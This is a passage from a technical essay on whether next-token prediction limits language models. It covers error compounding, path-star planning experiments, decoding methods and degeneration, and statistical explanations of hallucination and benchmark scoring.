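The evidence from reading behaviour is also mixed. Earlier studies usually found that models with lower perplexity were better at predicting how people read, but *Composition, Attention, or Both?* lists several later ones where lower perplexity did not make a model more human-like. Antonello and Huth's explanation is compatible with both results. By learning to predict, a network picks up many features of language that people also rely on, but it need not become more human-like as its predictions improve further.

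## Whether next-word training can teach planning

Planning means choosing an early step because of what has to come later. A poet who writes couplets, for example, often picks the rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. A language model has to write its words in order and cannot go back and change them. Critics argue that small errors pile up as it writes, or that learning to predict one word at a time never teaches it to look ahead.

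### Whether errors pile up

LeCun set out the argument about errors in the slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI*. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing an error. Lowering the rate to 0.1% cuts that chance to 18%, but the problem returns in longer answers. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at 1% and every 700 tokens at 0.1%. In his slides, LeCun calls language models "doomed" for this reason and says that only a major redesign could fix them. He repeated the claim at a New York University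 seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk is the same at every token. The exact probability is the product of (1 − e_t) over all tokens, where e_t is the risk at token t if all earlier tokens were right. This product shrinks exponentially only if e_t stays above some fixed level. Suppose a model never makes an error on half of its questions and has a 2% risk per token on the other half. Its average risk on a first token is still 1%, but it gets 51% of 200-token answers right, instead of the 13% expected from a uniform 1% risk, and never less than 50% at any length. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

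The formula also counts an answer as wrong if it contains any error. This is reasonable for copying an account number, where only one text is right. In most writing, many wordings are acceptable, and a badly chosen adjective doesn't make the answer wrong. If only ten of the 200 tokens decide whether an answer is right, and the model has a 1% risk of error at each of them, the answer is right about 90% of the time. Longer answers usually contain more such tokens, so the risk of a wrong answer still grows with length, but much more slowly than if every token mattered.

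Finally, a model can correct itself. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and replace it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests describing this with a model that switches between being on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each token and returns with probability r, the chance that it is on track after n tokens is

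$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With e at 1% and r at 5%, this levels off at 83%. Even if recovering is no more likely than going wrong, it levels off at 50%. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits systems that use a program to check their steps, but has reported no results.

METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. That would be hard to explain if every token carried a 1% risk of an error that couldn't be corrected, although the model had also been through reward training. LeCun's formula is therefore a good warning about work in which errors can't be corrected, but it doesn't describe language models in general well.

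### What the chain rule guarantees

Defenders of next-token prediction often answer critics by citing the chain rule of probability, by which next-token probabilities can describe any kind of text, including text by careful planners. For example, if poets choose a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet, a perfect predictor given the first line would assign each possible next word the probability that those poets would write it, so its couplets would be as well planned as theirs.

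Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this but point out that it shows only that such a predictor exists, and training still has to find it. They say LeCun's argument, which concerns errors a model makes while writing, also assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has largely learned the plan, and a program that checks its steps and backs up after a mistake might recover the whole plan from it.

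A network may be unable to predict the next word because the calculation is too hard, as with factoring the product of two huge primes. Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted a case in which the calculation is easy and the network could do it, but next-token training fails to teach it.

### A path that is easy to find backwards

Their task uses what they call a path-star graph, a set of paths that all start from one central point. Imagine a point numbered 7 with two paths leading away from it. One runs 7, 3, 12, 5, 9 and the other 7, 8, 1, 14, 6. The model receives the links in random order, each as a pair of numbers:

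12–5, 7–8, 14–6, 3–12, 1–14, 7–3, 5–9, 8–1

It then receives the start, 7, and the goal, 9, and has to write 7, 3, 12, 5, 9.

The easiest method is to work backwards. Only one link leads to 9, and it comes from 5. The link to 5 comes from 12, and the link to 12 comes from 3. So the path must first go from 7 to 3.

Teacher forcing makes most of this work unnecessary. When the model has to predict the number after 3, its input already contains the 3, so it can find the link that starts with 3 and copy the other end, 12. The same lookup gives 5 and then 9, all without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

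The lookup fails only at the first step, because two links start with 7. A model that has learned the lookup and guesses between 3 and 8 has a loss of 0.69 nats on that step and almost none on the others. Its average loss is therefore low, even though it chooses the wrong path half the time.

Training should push the model to reduce the remaining 0.69 nats of loss, but it gives little guidance on how. Choosing 3 requires three backward steps, and a network that gets two right and one wrong still does no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the network then has to search blindly through combinations of operations. With ten candidate operations per step, there would be 1,000 combinations for three steps and a billion billion for 18.

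The later numbers could have helped the network learn the method one step at a time, because predicting 5 from the links and the goal alone takes one backward step, predicting 12 takes two, and predicting 3 takes three. But once the lookup predicts 5 and 12 correctly, the loss on them is close to zero, so they no longer teach the network anything.

### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 such graphs: a small transformer and a Mamba (a different kind of network), both from scratch, and the pre-trained GPT-2 Large. They then tested the networks on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often each network wrote the whole path correctly. Path length includes the start.

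| Training method | Network | 2 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 5 | 10 paths, length 5 | 2 paths, length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of path | None | 50% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Standard | Small transformer | 49.8% | 19.1% | 8.1% | 49.1% |
| Standard | GPT-2 Large | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 49.2% |
| Standard | Mamba | 48.5% | 20.2% | 9.3% | 48.7% |
| Reversed | Small transformer | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
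| Reversed | GPT-2 Large | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Reversed | Mamba | 98.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| Teacherless | Small transformer | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 Large | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Teacherless | Mamba | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With standard training, all three networks did about as well as random guessing, although they fitted their training examples perfectly. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time on these graphs, whether or not it led to the goal. This shows that they had learned to look up each next step on a path but had learned nothing about the goal.

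In reversed training, the networks wrote the path from the goal to the start, so they could find each number with a lookup. The high scores show that the networks could follow the links and that the obstacle was the order in which they had to write the answer.

Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the earlier numbers of the answer with meaningless tokens. The network has to predict the whole path from the links and the goal, which makes the Clever Hans cheat impossible. With five paths, GPT-2 Large learned the later numbers before the earlier ones, as you would expect if it was working backwards. But teacherless training is difficult, and in most of the failures the networks could not fit even the training examples.

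In another experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step of the path, and it still did no better than chance. So the first step is hard to learn on its own, even without the cheat. The cheat does harm by keeping the model from learning things from the rest of the path that would make the first step learnable.

The networks also made few of the errors that LeCun's argument is about. Given the right first step, the small transformer completed paths of length 40 almost as reliably as short ones.

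Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no procedure added after training can recover a plan from a model like this. They are right about the plan, but the answer is easy to recover here. A model that picks one of five paths at random and follows it correctly will reach the goal one time in five, and a simple program can check where each path ends. With ten attempts, the model would reach the goal at least once 89% of the time.

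Reward training would not obviously teach the model to choose the right first step immediately, because the reward would only indicate whether that step was right, and training on the first step already does that. It would help more if the model could write some working before its answer. A model that first wrote the path backwards could then copy it in the right order, and the reversed experiment shows that networks easily learn to write it backwards.

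### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that the failure depends on details of how the task is set up. He trained small transformers on a constant supply of new graphs with two to five paths. Standard training still failed, but several changes let at least some networks learn the task on small graphs:

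- He hid or replaced some of the earlier numbers in the answer, so that the lookup did not always work.
- He trained the networks on branching trees and tested them on plain paths.
- He chose the goal at random from anywhere along the path instead of always using the end.
- He mixed paths of different lengths.
- He trained the networks to rank all the remaining numbers of the path in order, which goes beyond next-token prediction.

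Frydenlund argues that each change helps by giving the network easier versions of the same problem. If the goal in the example is 12 instead of 9, finding the first step takes one backward step instead of three. Once the network has learned that, it can go on to more distant goals. The Clever Hans cheat still works when the goals or lengths vary, so learning the task doesn't require preventing it.

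He also doubts that choosing a path is the hard part. In one variation, he had the networks begin by listing the first and last points of every path in matching pairs. They learned to find both sets of points but usually could not match them, and they learned the full task in only 4 of 80 runs. This suggests that they had trouble following several links in a row, even when they did not have to choose between paths.

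Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed the training text and kept the ordinary next-token loss. They copied a later part of the answer to an earlier position, between two special markers. In the example, the answer 7, 3, 12, 5, 9 might become 7, [12, 5], 3, 12, 5, 9. The model also trained on unaltered examples. Its accuracy rose to 100% from 50% with two short paths, 20% with five, and 5% with twenty, even when it did not write the inserted part before answering.

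This method fits Frydenlund's explanation. To predict the numbers between the markers, the model has to work back from the goal, and when the inserted part is only "5", one backward step is enough. But with two paths of length 10, the model's accuracy stayed near 50% unless it first wrote its own inserted part. When it did, accuracy reached 91% if the inserted parts had varied during training, and 57% if they had always come from the same place.

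The method also helped models trace the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of mutually connected points in a network. Accuracy on the hardest version of this task rose from 27% to 48%.

These results refute the strongest reading of the original experiment, that next-token training cannot teach this kind of lookahead, but they do not show that it teaches lookahead well. None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as he added paths or made them longer, and when he varied the goal in a setup closer to the original, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

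### When the network has memorised the graph

In all these experiments, the model had to find its way through a graph it had never seen. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead had networks memorise one huge path-star graph. Some training examples gave a point and one of its neighbours, while others gave the end of a path and asked for the whole path from the centre. The test used ends whose full paths had not appeared in training.

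Standard next-token training now worked on graphs of up to 50,000 points and paths of up to ten steps. It worked even when the path examples trained the networks only on the first step, which the networks in the original task could not learn. On some graphs, the networks chose the first step correctly for every new path.

The researchers attribute this to the vectors the network learned for the points. Points on the same path ended up with similar vectors, even though training had only paired direct neighbours. The network could choose the first step by comparing the vector for the end of the path with those for the points next to the centre. That takes one comparison instead of a chain of backward steps.

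These similar vectors appeared even when the networks trained only on pairs of neighbours. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cannot fully explain why, because a plain list of neighbours would fit the training data just as well, and on small graphs the networks could learn such a list much faster. For the large graphs, giving the pairs in both directions was important.

This makes the original failure look narrower. A pre-trained language model stores many relations among words, people and ideas in its weights, and it may plan with these more easily than with unfamiliar links listed in its prompt. But the evidence so far comes only from artificial graphs.

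### Plans with more than one good ending

The path-star task has one right answer, but writing tasks usually have many. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, designed four tasks in which a model has to produce something valid that did not appear in its training text. They compare one task to writing a riddle whose answer connects two unrelated things, as "sneakers" connects spies and shoes. The writer has to think of the answer before writing the riddle, even though the answer comes at the end.

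In that task, a hidden network links parents to their children, and the model has to write two children followed by the parent they share. The simplest method is to choose a parent and then two of its children. With teacher forcing, however, the model is given both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. It then has to learn separately which children can follow which.

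This makes learning slower but not impossible. If 100 parents each have 50 children, there are 5,000 parent-child links but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A model needs enough examples to learn the links if it plans, but enough to cover the pairs if it does not.

Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and counted how many of its outputs were valid, new and different from one another. On the two tasks that required finding connections, models given a mixture of teacherless and ordinary training scored up to about five times as high as models given only ordinary training. The latter lost points mostly by repeating their training examples. Teacherless training helped a much smaller transformer little or not at all.

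Reversing the text does not always solve the problem. In three of the four tasks, every part of the answer depends on the others in the same way. One such task is to write three points that are all linked to one another. No order of writing makes these tasks easy, so a model has to learn the pattern as a whole.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

There is also direct evidence that models trained in the usual way do some planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and its internal representations already included "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it wrote any of that line.

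When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though "green" did not rhyme. The model was therefore using the representation of the ending to choose the words before it. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens to change the word at the end of a rhyming line.

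The way transformers learn helps explain how next-token training could teach planning. When a network predicts a token, it uses the vectors it computed at earlier positions, so the loss on that token trains those earlier computations too. Training can therefore shape what the network computes at the end of the first line to improve its predictions throughout the second.

Partial success at planning also lowers the training loss on a poem. A network that gives some probability to the next line ending in "rabbit" can give more probability to words like "starving" or "hopped" earlier in that line. If this raises the probability of one such word from 0.02 to 0.03, the loss on that word falls by 0.41 nats, even if the ending is still uncertain. In the path-star task, getting most of the backward steps right does not lower the loss.

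A couplet requires only a very short plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the experiment does not show how much of its planning ability came from predicting text. Pre-training may have been enough for much of it, since the base model that Dehaene and Naccache describe already had the flexible concepts that Gurnee's group studied.

### How much carries over to ordinary text

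Standard training fails as it did on path-star graphs only when four conditions hold at once. An early choice must depend on a long chain of steps, and the rest of the text must be easy to predict once that choice is visible. The training text must also lack easier versions of the problem and must not show the working before the choice.

Some polished writing doesn't show how the author found a key step. The textbook proof that there are infinitely many primes starts by multiplying all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adding one. The next steps follow almost mechanically from that number, but the reader doesn't see how the author thought of using it. A model could learn to predict the later steps of many such proofs without learning how to find the first.

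However, the web also contains short proofs that need only one trick, lectures that explain why a trick works, and forum posts by people trying to find one. In Frydenlund's experiments, that kind of variety made the path-star task learnable. A model may also have stored a well-known trick in its weights, along with when to use it. The failure is therefore most likely when a model must solve a problem that is new to it and needs many connected steps, without writing out any working.

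Planning is harder to judge in stories than in path-finding. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to have been a double agent who failed on purpose. An author has to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal. But the betrayal comes first in the text, so a model trained on such stories may learn only to explain it afterwards. They suspect that the model would then write arbitrary twists followed by contrived explanations. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text or to much larger models. Writing out the intermediate steps first suits path-finding but may not suit fiction, where it is unclear what those steps should be.

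The closest test on natural text gave a weak result. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and compared summaries of equal quality. Teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one collection of articles, and on another the difference was not always noticeable. But a summary needs much less planning than a plot twist, because the article already supplies the events.

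## Whether probable text is coherent and true

A language model gives every possible text a probability. Researchers who tried to have models write the most probable text often got endless repetition, and sometimes no text at all. Other ways of choosing tokens give much better writing, but fluent and typical text can still be false.

### The likeliest sequence is not a typical one

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, because changing any head to a tail makes the sequence nine times less probable. But the chance of 100 heads is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Almost every run contains tails, and about 94% contain between 5 and 15.

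If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, any particular sequence of 100 flips with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than 100 heads. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly ten tails is about 13%.

For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a perfect predictor's average loss is 0.105 nats per toss on a run of 100 heads and 0.325 on a run of 90 heads and ten tails. The second figure is the coin's entropy, and the average loss on long runs is nearly always close to it. Similarly, a text that is far more predictable to a good model than human writing is probably odd rather than exceptionally good. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes high-probability text as "typical, not correct", but text with the very highest probability is not even typical.

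The most probable text can also be better than typical text. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine 100-word stories whose writers misspell each word with a probability of one in ten. A typical story has about ten misspellings, but the most probable one has none. (They put the chance of a story without misspellings at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but it is the same 1 in 38,000 as for the coin.)

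### Repetition and nucleus sampling

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens and compared several ways of choosing those tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. It can miss the most probable text, because a less probable token may lead to a much more probable continuation. Beam search therefore keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones.

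The table shows the perplexity of the results under GPT-2 itself, and how often a passage ended by repeating a phrase at least three times:

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
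| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far too predictable. The text also fell into loops, in which each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable.

Sampling from all tokens avoided loops but drifted into nonsense, because the many improbable tokens together come up fairly often.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to remove these tokens. At each step, a program finds the smallest set N of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p:

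$$\sum_{w\in N} P(w\mid \text{context})\ge p$$

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, called the nucleus. It discards all other tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from them. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", a p of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities add up to 0.92. Rescaling raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.48, and the token "that" can no longer appear. The size of the nucleus changes with the context. After "The capital of France is", it might contain only "Paris", while after "She bought a" it might contain hundreds of words.

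Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some chance of coming next in real text. This guarantee does not rule out false statements.

Holtzman and colleagues argued that maximising probability causes trouble because people avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps moving from predictable words to less probable, more informative ones. They doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem. But sampling from a perfect predictor would reproduce human writing, including the informative words. People's avoidance of the obvious is therefore a reason not to pick the most probable text, but it doesn't show that models shouldn't learn to predict.

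The nonsense that comes from sampling, by contrast, results from errors in the model's probabilities. GPT-2's samples had nearly twice the perplexity of human text, but would have had about the same perplexity if its probabilities had been right. Nucleus sampling hides these errors without correcting them. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) similarly argues that changing how a model picks tokens does not solve the underlying problem with training for likelihood.

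Greedy decoding works well when one continuation is much more probable than the rest. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B reproduces a passage from the first Harry Potter book word for word because the book's next word is extremely probable at every step.

Low perplexity is a poor sign of good writing. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used several methods to push models towards topics such as carrots, then measured the perplexity of the output with a separate model. Of five sample texts, the one with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, repeated "carrots are carrot" over and over. A plain, fluent description of carrots scored 5.15, and the grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31.

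Across 48 averages, each for one model and one method, perplexity had a correlation of 0 with fluency scores from another language model. The share of different words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with those scores. Some of the methods cause a lot of repetition, so perplexity might correlate with fluency in ordinary text. Macocco and colleagues accept that perplexity may be suitable for the separate purpose of comparing models.

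### When the best answer is no answer

Beam search only approximates the most probable text. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the actual most probable translations for a transformer that translated English news into German. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so their program could drop a partial translation once it became less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far.

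For 51.8% of 2,169 sentences, the model gave an empty translation a higher probability than any other. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time, never returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, beam search scored 30.3, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. A stronger model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of the sentences.

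Suppose that a translation model gives an empty translation a probability of 0.001, and gives each token of the best 20-token translation a probability of 0.5. The whole 20-token translation has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so the empty translation is about 1,000 times more probable. A model that samples its tokens would still write nothing only about once in 1,000 attempts. The problem is worse for longer sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

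*Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, in which a program misses the most probable translation, from model errors, in which the model gives more probability to a worse translation. Stahlberg and Byrne call the empty translations a serious model error. Yet when they required the program to match the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search's 37.0, on the roughly half of the sentences they tested this way. The model could therefore rank translations of the right length sensibly.

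Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can prefer a useless output. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and that a small share ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A bad output is then the most probable one unless

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10}<\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2^{100}}$$

This requires ε to be below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. One faulty example in a trillion would be far too many, even though sampling would almost never produce the fault.

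Experiments by Yoshida and colleagues fit this explanation. For LLaMA-7B, a base model, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The exceptions were mostly questions with a single factual answer, which leave little room for variety. For two instruction-tuned versions, whose tuning examples always contained full responses, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The researchers do not claim that real models fit their training data perfectly, so some of the empty outputs may also come from poor predictions.

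### Likely sentences in place of correct ones

Probability can also affect accuracy on tasks with exactly one right answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. The rule fully determines the answer, so it should not matter how likely people are to write the hidden sentence. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The coded texts in the two groups were similarly probable.

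The researchers then changed one word in some likely sentences. When the right answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Across these sentences, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 both produced the likely version more often than the correct one. When letters had moved ten places, which is much rarer on the web, GPT-4 sometimes wrote a famous line such as "To be or not to be" instead of the message.

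Bayes' rule explains why this might happen:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{code})\propto P(\text{answer})\times P(\text{code}\mid\text{answer})$$

Suppose "own" is 5,000 times more probable than "owl" at the end of that sentence, and the model's uncertain reading of the code favours "owl" by 100 to 1. Taking both into account, "own" is still 50 times more probable. If the model decoded well enough to favour "owl" by 10,000 to 1, "owl" would be twice as probable as "own". Someone reading a badly printed page would be right to guess this way, and it is a mistake here only because the model could have decoded the letter exactly.

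Training on reasoning should therefore reduce the effect, and it does. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with a preview version of o1, which scored 92% on the most probable answers and 47% on the least probable. It also used more reasoning tokens on improbable answers. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost perfectly, whereas GPT-4 had scored 3%. But when the decoded answers were less probable, it was still better at undoing the common shift of 13 places than the rare shift of 12.

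The researchers suggest that the effect may persist because the model favours likely text while it writes its reasoning, or because it favours lines of reasoning that lead to likely answers. They propose having models run ordinary code for such tasks, which would avoid both problems.

That test dates from October 2024, and it seems nobody has directly repeated it on a newer model. *CipherBank* (2025) tested other ciphers and found that chat models' wrong answers tended to be coherent text, which is consistent with the effect but does not isolate it. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses a cipher task to measure which shifts a model tends to choose when the input doesn't favour any of them. It is therefore uncertain how much likely answers help current reasoning models.

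### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

A model that predicts text accurately will reproduce the common misconceptions in its training text. It can also produce false statements, usually called hallucinations, even when all of its training text was true.

Suppose a text begins "Her birthday is" and goes on to give a date, and the model has no information about the person. The model minimises its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, for a loss of about 5.9 nats. Giving half of its probability to "unknown" would raise the loss by 0.69 nats. Prediction training therefore teaches the model to guess wherever writers usually knew the answer.

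In 2025, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and others proved a general version of this. They compared writing true statements with an apparently easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task come from the training text, all of it assumed to be true, and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can do the task if a program accepts every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of false output then satisfies

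$$\text{err}_{\text{write}}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{classify}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

|V| is the number of valid statements, usually much smaller than |E|. The term δ compares two totals for the statements that the program accepts: their probability under the model and their probability in the training text. Kalai's group argues that training on the loss makes δ small, because otherwise scaling these probabilities up or down would reduce the loss further.

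The inequality holds because both kinds of mistake by the program imply that the model puts probability on errors. If the program accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the program rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability, and the missing probability goes to alternatives, most of which are errors.

A question about a person's birthday has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, so the program rejects them all and is wrong on half of the test. The inequality then implies that at least 99.7% of the model's answers will be false, which is how often a random date is wrong.

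Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from another's. For such facts, Kalai's group used Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 200,000 of a million mentions of birthdays are of people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions should concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of questions about birthdays wrong, apart from correction terms that shrink as the data grow.

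The proof would apply to any method that fits probabilities to the same text, not only to predicting one token at a time. It does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would predict human writing poorly.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but Kalai and his colleagues argue that popular benchmarks discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

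When OpenAI announced the work, it gave an example from a test of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If the test added one point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

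Kalai's group proposes that benchmarks state a confidence level t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

Their case about benchmarks is weaker than the theorem. They argue from incentives and report no experiment in which changing the scoring made hallucinations rarer. Developers can already reward caution in post-training whatever the benchmarks do, as OpenAI did when it told InstructGPT's labelers to favour humility. They may hold back because customers would rather get an answer than be told the model doesn't know, and new scoring rules would not change that. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. It would do little about a misconception the model holds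 with 95% confidence.

### Lower perplexity with more false claims

A model that predicts better because it has learned more facts should still hallucinate less. But perplexity can fall for other reasons, as comparisons of models by loss have shown. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single passage.

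The model trained with noise had lower average perplexity on many science topics than the model trained without it. But when the models wrote articles on these topics, an automated check found support for 53.6% of the noise-trained model's claims, compared with 56.1% of the other model's. On AI topics, the figures were 33.8% and 37.7%, though that difference was not statistically significant. The noise also flattened the model's probabilities, which can lower an overconfident model's loss without teaching it any facts.

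The differences are small, and GPT-J dates from 2021. The automated check relied on another language model, whose judgments of whether the source supported a claim often differed from people's. Five graduate students who assessed a sample of the AI articles did find more unsupported claims from the model trained with noise. The result shows that lower perplexity doesn't always bring greater factual accuracy, but it is weak evidence about ordinary pre-training because a privacy method is an unusual way to lower perplexity.

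### Faults of training and faults of token choice

A developer can separate faults in the network from faults in how a program picks tokens by keeping the network fixed and changing the picking method. If the fault disappears, the network's probabilities already contained a better answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies this to reasoning and argues that greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can hide abilities that appear when a model samples several solutions. Such an ability depends on both the network and the decoding method.

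False answers can come from either kind of fault. In the invented cases below, each answer is a single token:

| Case | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Right with greedy decoding | Right with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model half knows | 40% | 5% | Always | 40% of the time |
| A common misconception | 30% | 60% | Never | 30% of the time |
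| A birthday it has never seen | 0.3% | 0.3% | Almost never | 0.3% of the time |

Sampling causes most of the errors on the half-known fact, since the right answer is already the most probable one. With the misconception, the network is predicting perfectly if 60% of writers give the wrong answer, so the fault lies in using human text as the target. For the unseen birthday, no way of choosing among the dates can fix the problem because the training data lack the fact, and the objective makes matters worse by favouring a guess over an admission of ignorance.

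The right temperature therefore depends on both the task and what the model knows. Lowering it would make the model get the half-known fact right, but also repeat the misconception nearly every time.

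## Whether other pre-training objectives do better

If next-token prediction causes the failures of language models, a different objective should produce better models from the same text and computation. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, blame it for many of these failures, including poor planning, and sort the proposed alternatives into five families. But most of the alternatives researchers have tested add to next-token prediction instead of replacing it, and few of the tests give the alternative and ordinary next-token prediction the same amount of computation.

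### Predicting concepts

In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) object that the next-word prediction loss penalizes paraphrases. If a text has "mom", a model gets no credit for the probability it gave to "mother". They argue that this ties models too closely to a text's wording and not closely enough to its meaning.

This is true of any single sentence, but training averages the loss over many. Suppose that after "She called her", 60% of writers put "mother", 30% put "mom" and 10% put "mum". A model that matches these shares has an average loss of 0.90 nats. A model that puts 98% on "mother" and 1% on each of the others has an average loss of 1.85 nats. Training therefore penalises a model for neglecting paraphrases, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each one.

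A weaker version of the objection still holds. Each text shows only one wording, so a model may need many examples to learn that another would also fit. Training it with information about which words are interchangeable could speed this up.

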